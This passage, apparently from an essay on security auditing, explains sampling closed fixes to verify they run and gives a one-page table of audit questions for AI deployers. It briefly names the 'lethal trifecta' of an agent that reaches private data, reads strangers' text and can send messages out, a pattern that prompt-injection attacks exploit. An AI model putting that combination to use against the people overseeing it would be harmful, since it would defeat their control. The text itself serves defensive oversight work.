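Suppose a company says it has closed 400 flaws. An auditor would learn more by picking ten at random and checking whether each fix is running than by asking for the list. If 20% of the fixes are missing, a sample of ten has an 89% chance of including at least one missing fix (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If only 5% are missing, the chance drops to 40%, so the auditor needs a larger sample to find rarer failures. This check is worth doing because OpenAI found that some of its own patches had not reached its servers.

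Even a good audit takes time that engineers could spend on repairs, and companies will focus mostly on whatever the auditor tests. Auditors can limit that narrow focus by changing part of the test each year without announcing the change. The kitchenware retailer doesn't need a $300,000 audit of an agent that could lose it $14,000. It could instead hire an outside tester for two days, give them access to the records and the live system, and ask for written answers to a short list of questions.

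### One page of questions

In *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony to a US House subcommittee on behalf of the Frontier Model Forum, Meserole (2026) argues that most of the important controls for frontier AI are ordinary ones, such as access limits, penetration tests and continuous monitoring. An outside judge can therefore ask a frontier lab and a retailer many of the same questions. One is whether an agent, like the retailer's refund agent, can reach private data, reads material from strangers and can send messages out, a combination Meserole calls the "lethal trifecta".

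The judge should choose the samples and speak to staff without their managers present.

| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Who could stop this system tonight, and how quickly? | An unannounced rehearsal outside office hours, with the time it took |
| What has changed since the last full test? | Versions, tools and permissions taken from the system itself, next to the test dates |
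| Which risks have you accepted? | The signed register, and the new evidence behind three recent renewals |
| Who tried to break in this year, and how far did they get? | The testers' full reports, including what the company told them not to touch and when staff noticed them |
| Does any agent combine private data, strangers' text and a way to send messages out? | A list of every agent's permissions, and the controls on any agent that has all three |
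| Are your fixes running? | Ten closed flaws that the judge picks and checks on live machines |
| Which weaknesses have come back? | Two years of findings, which someone outside the team has sorted by cause |
| What happened to the last five people who raised a serious concern? | Each file from the first message to the final answer, private interviews, and their pay and roles since |
| When did security last delay a launch? | The decision record, and an interview with the person who caused the delay |
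| What can your reviewers and evaluators not see? | Their access lists, and every request the company refused, with the reason |
| Which attackers are your defences not meant to stop? | A written statement that the board has accepted, and an outside test against the strongest attacker the company claims it can stop |
| What would make today's answers out of date? | A list of conditions, and the name of the person who must tell the judge when one changes |
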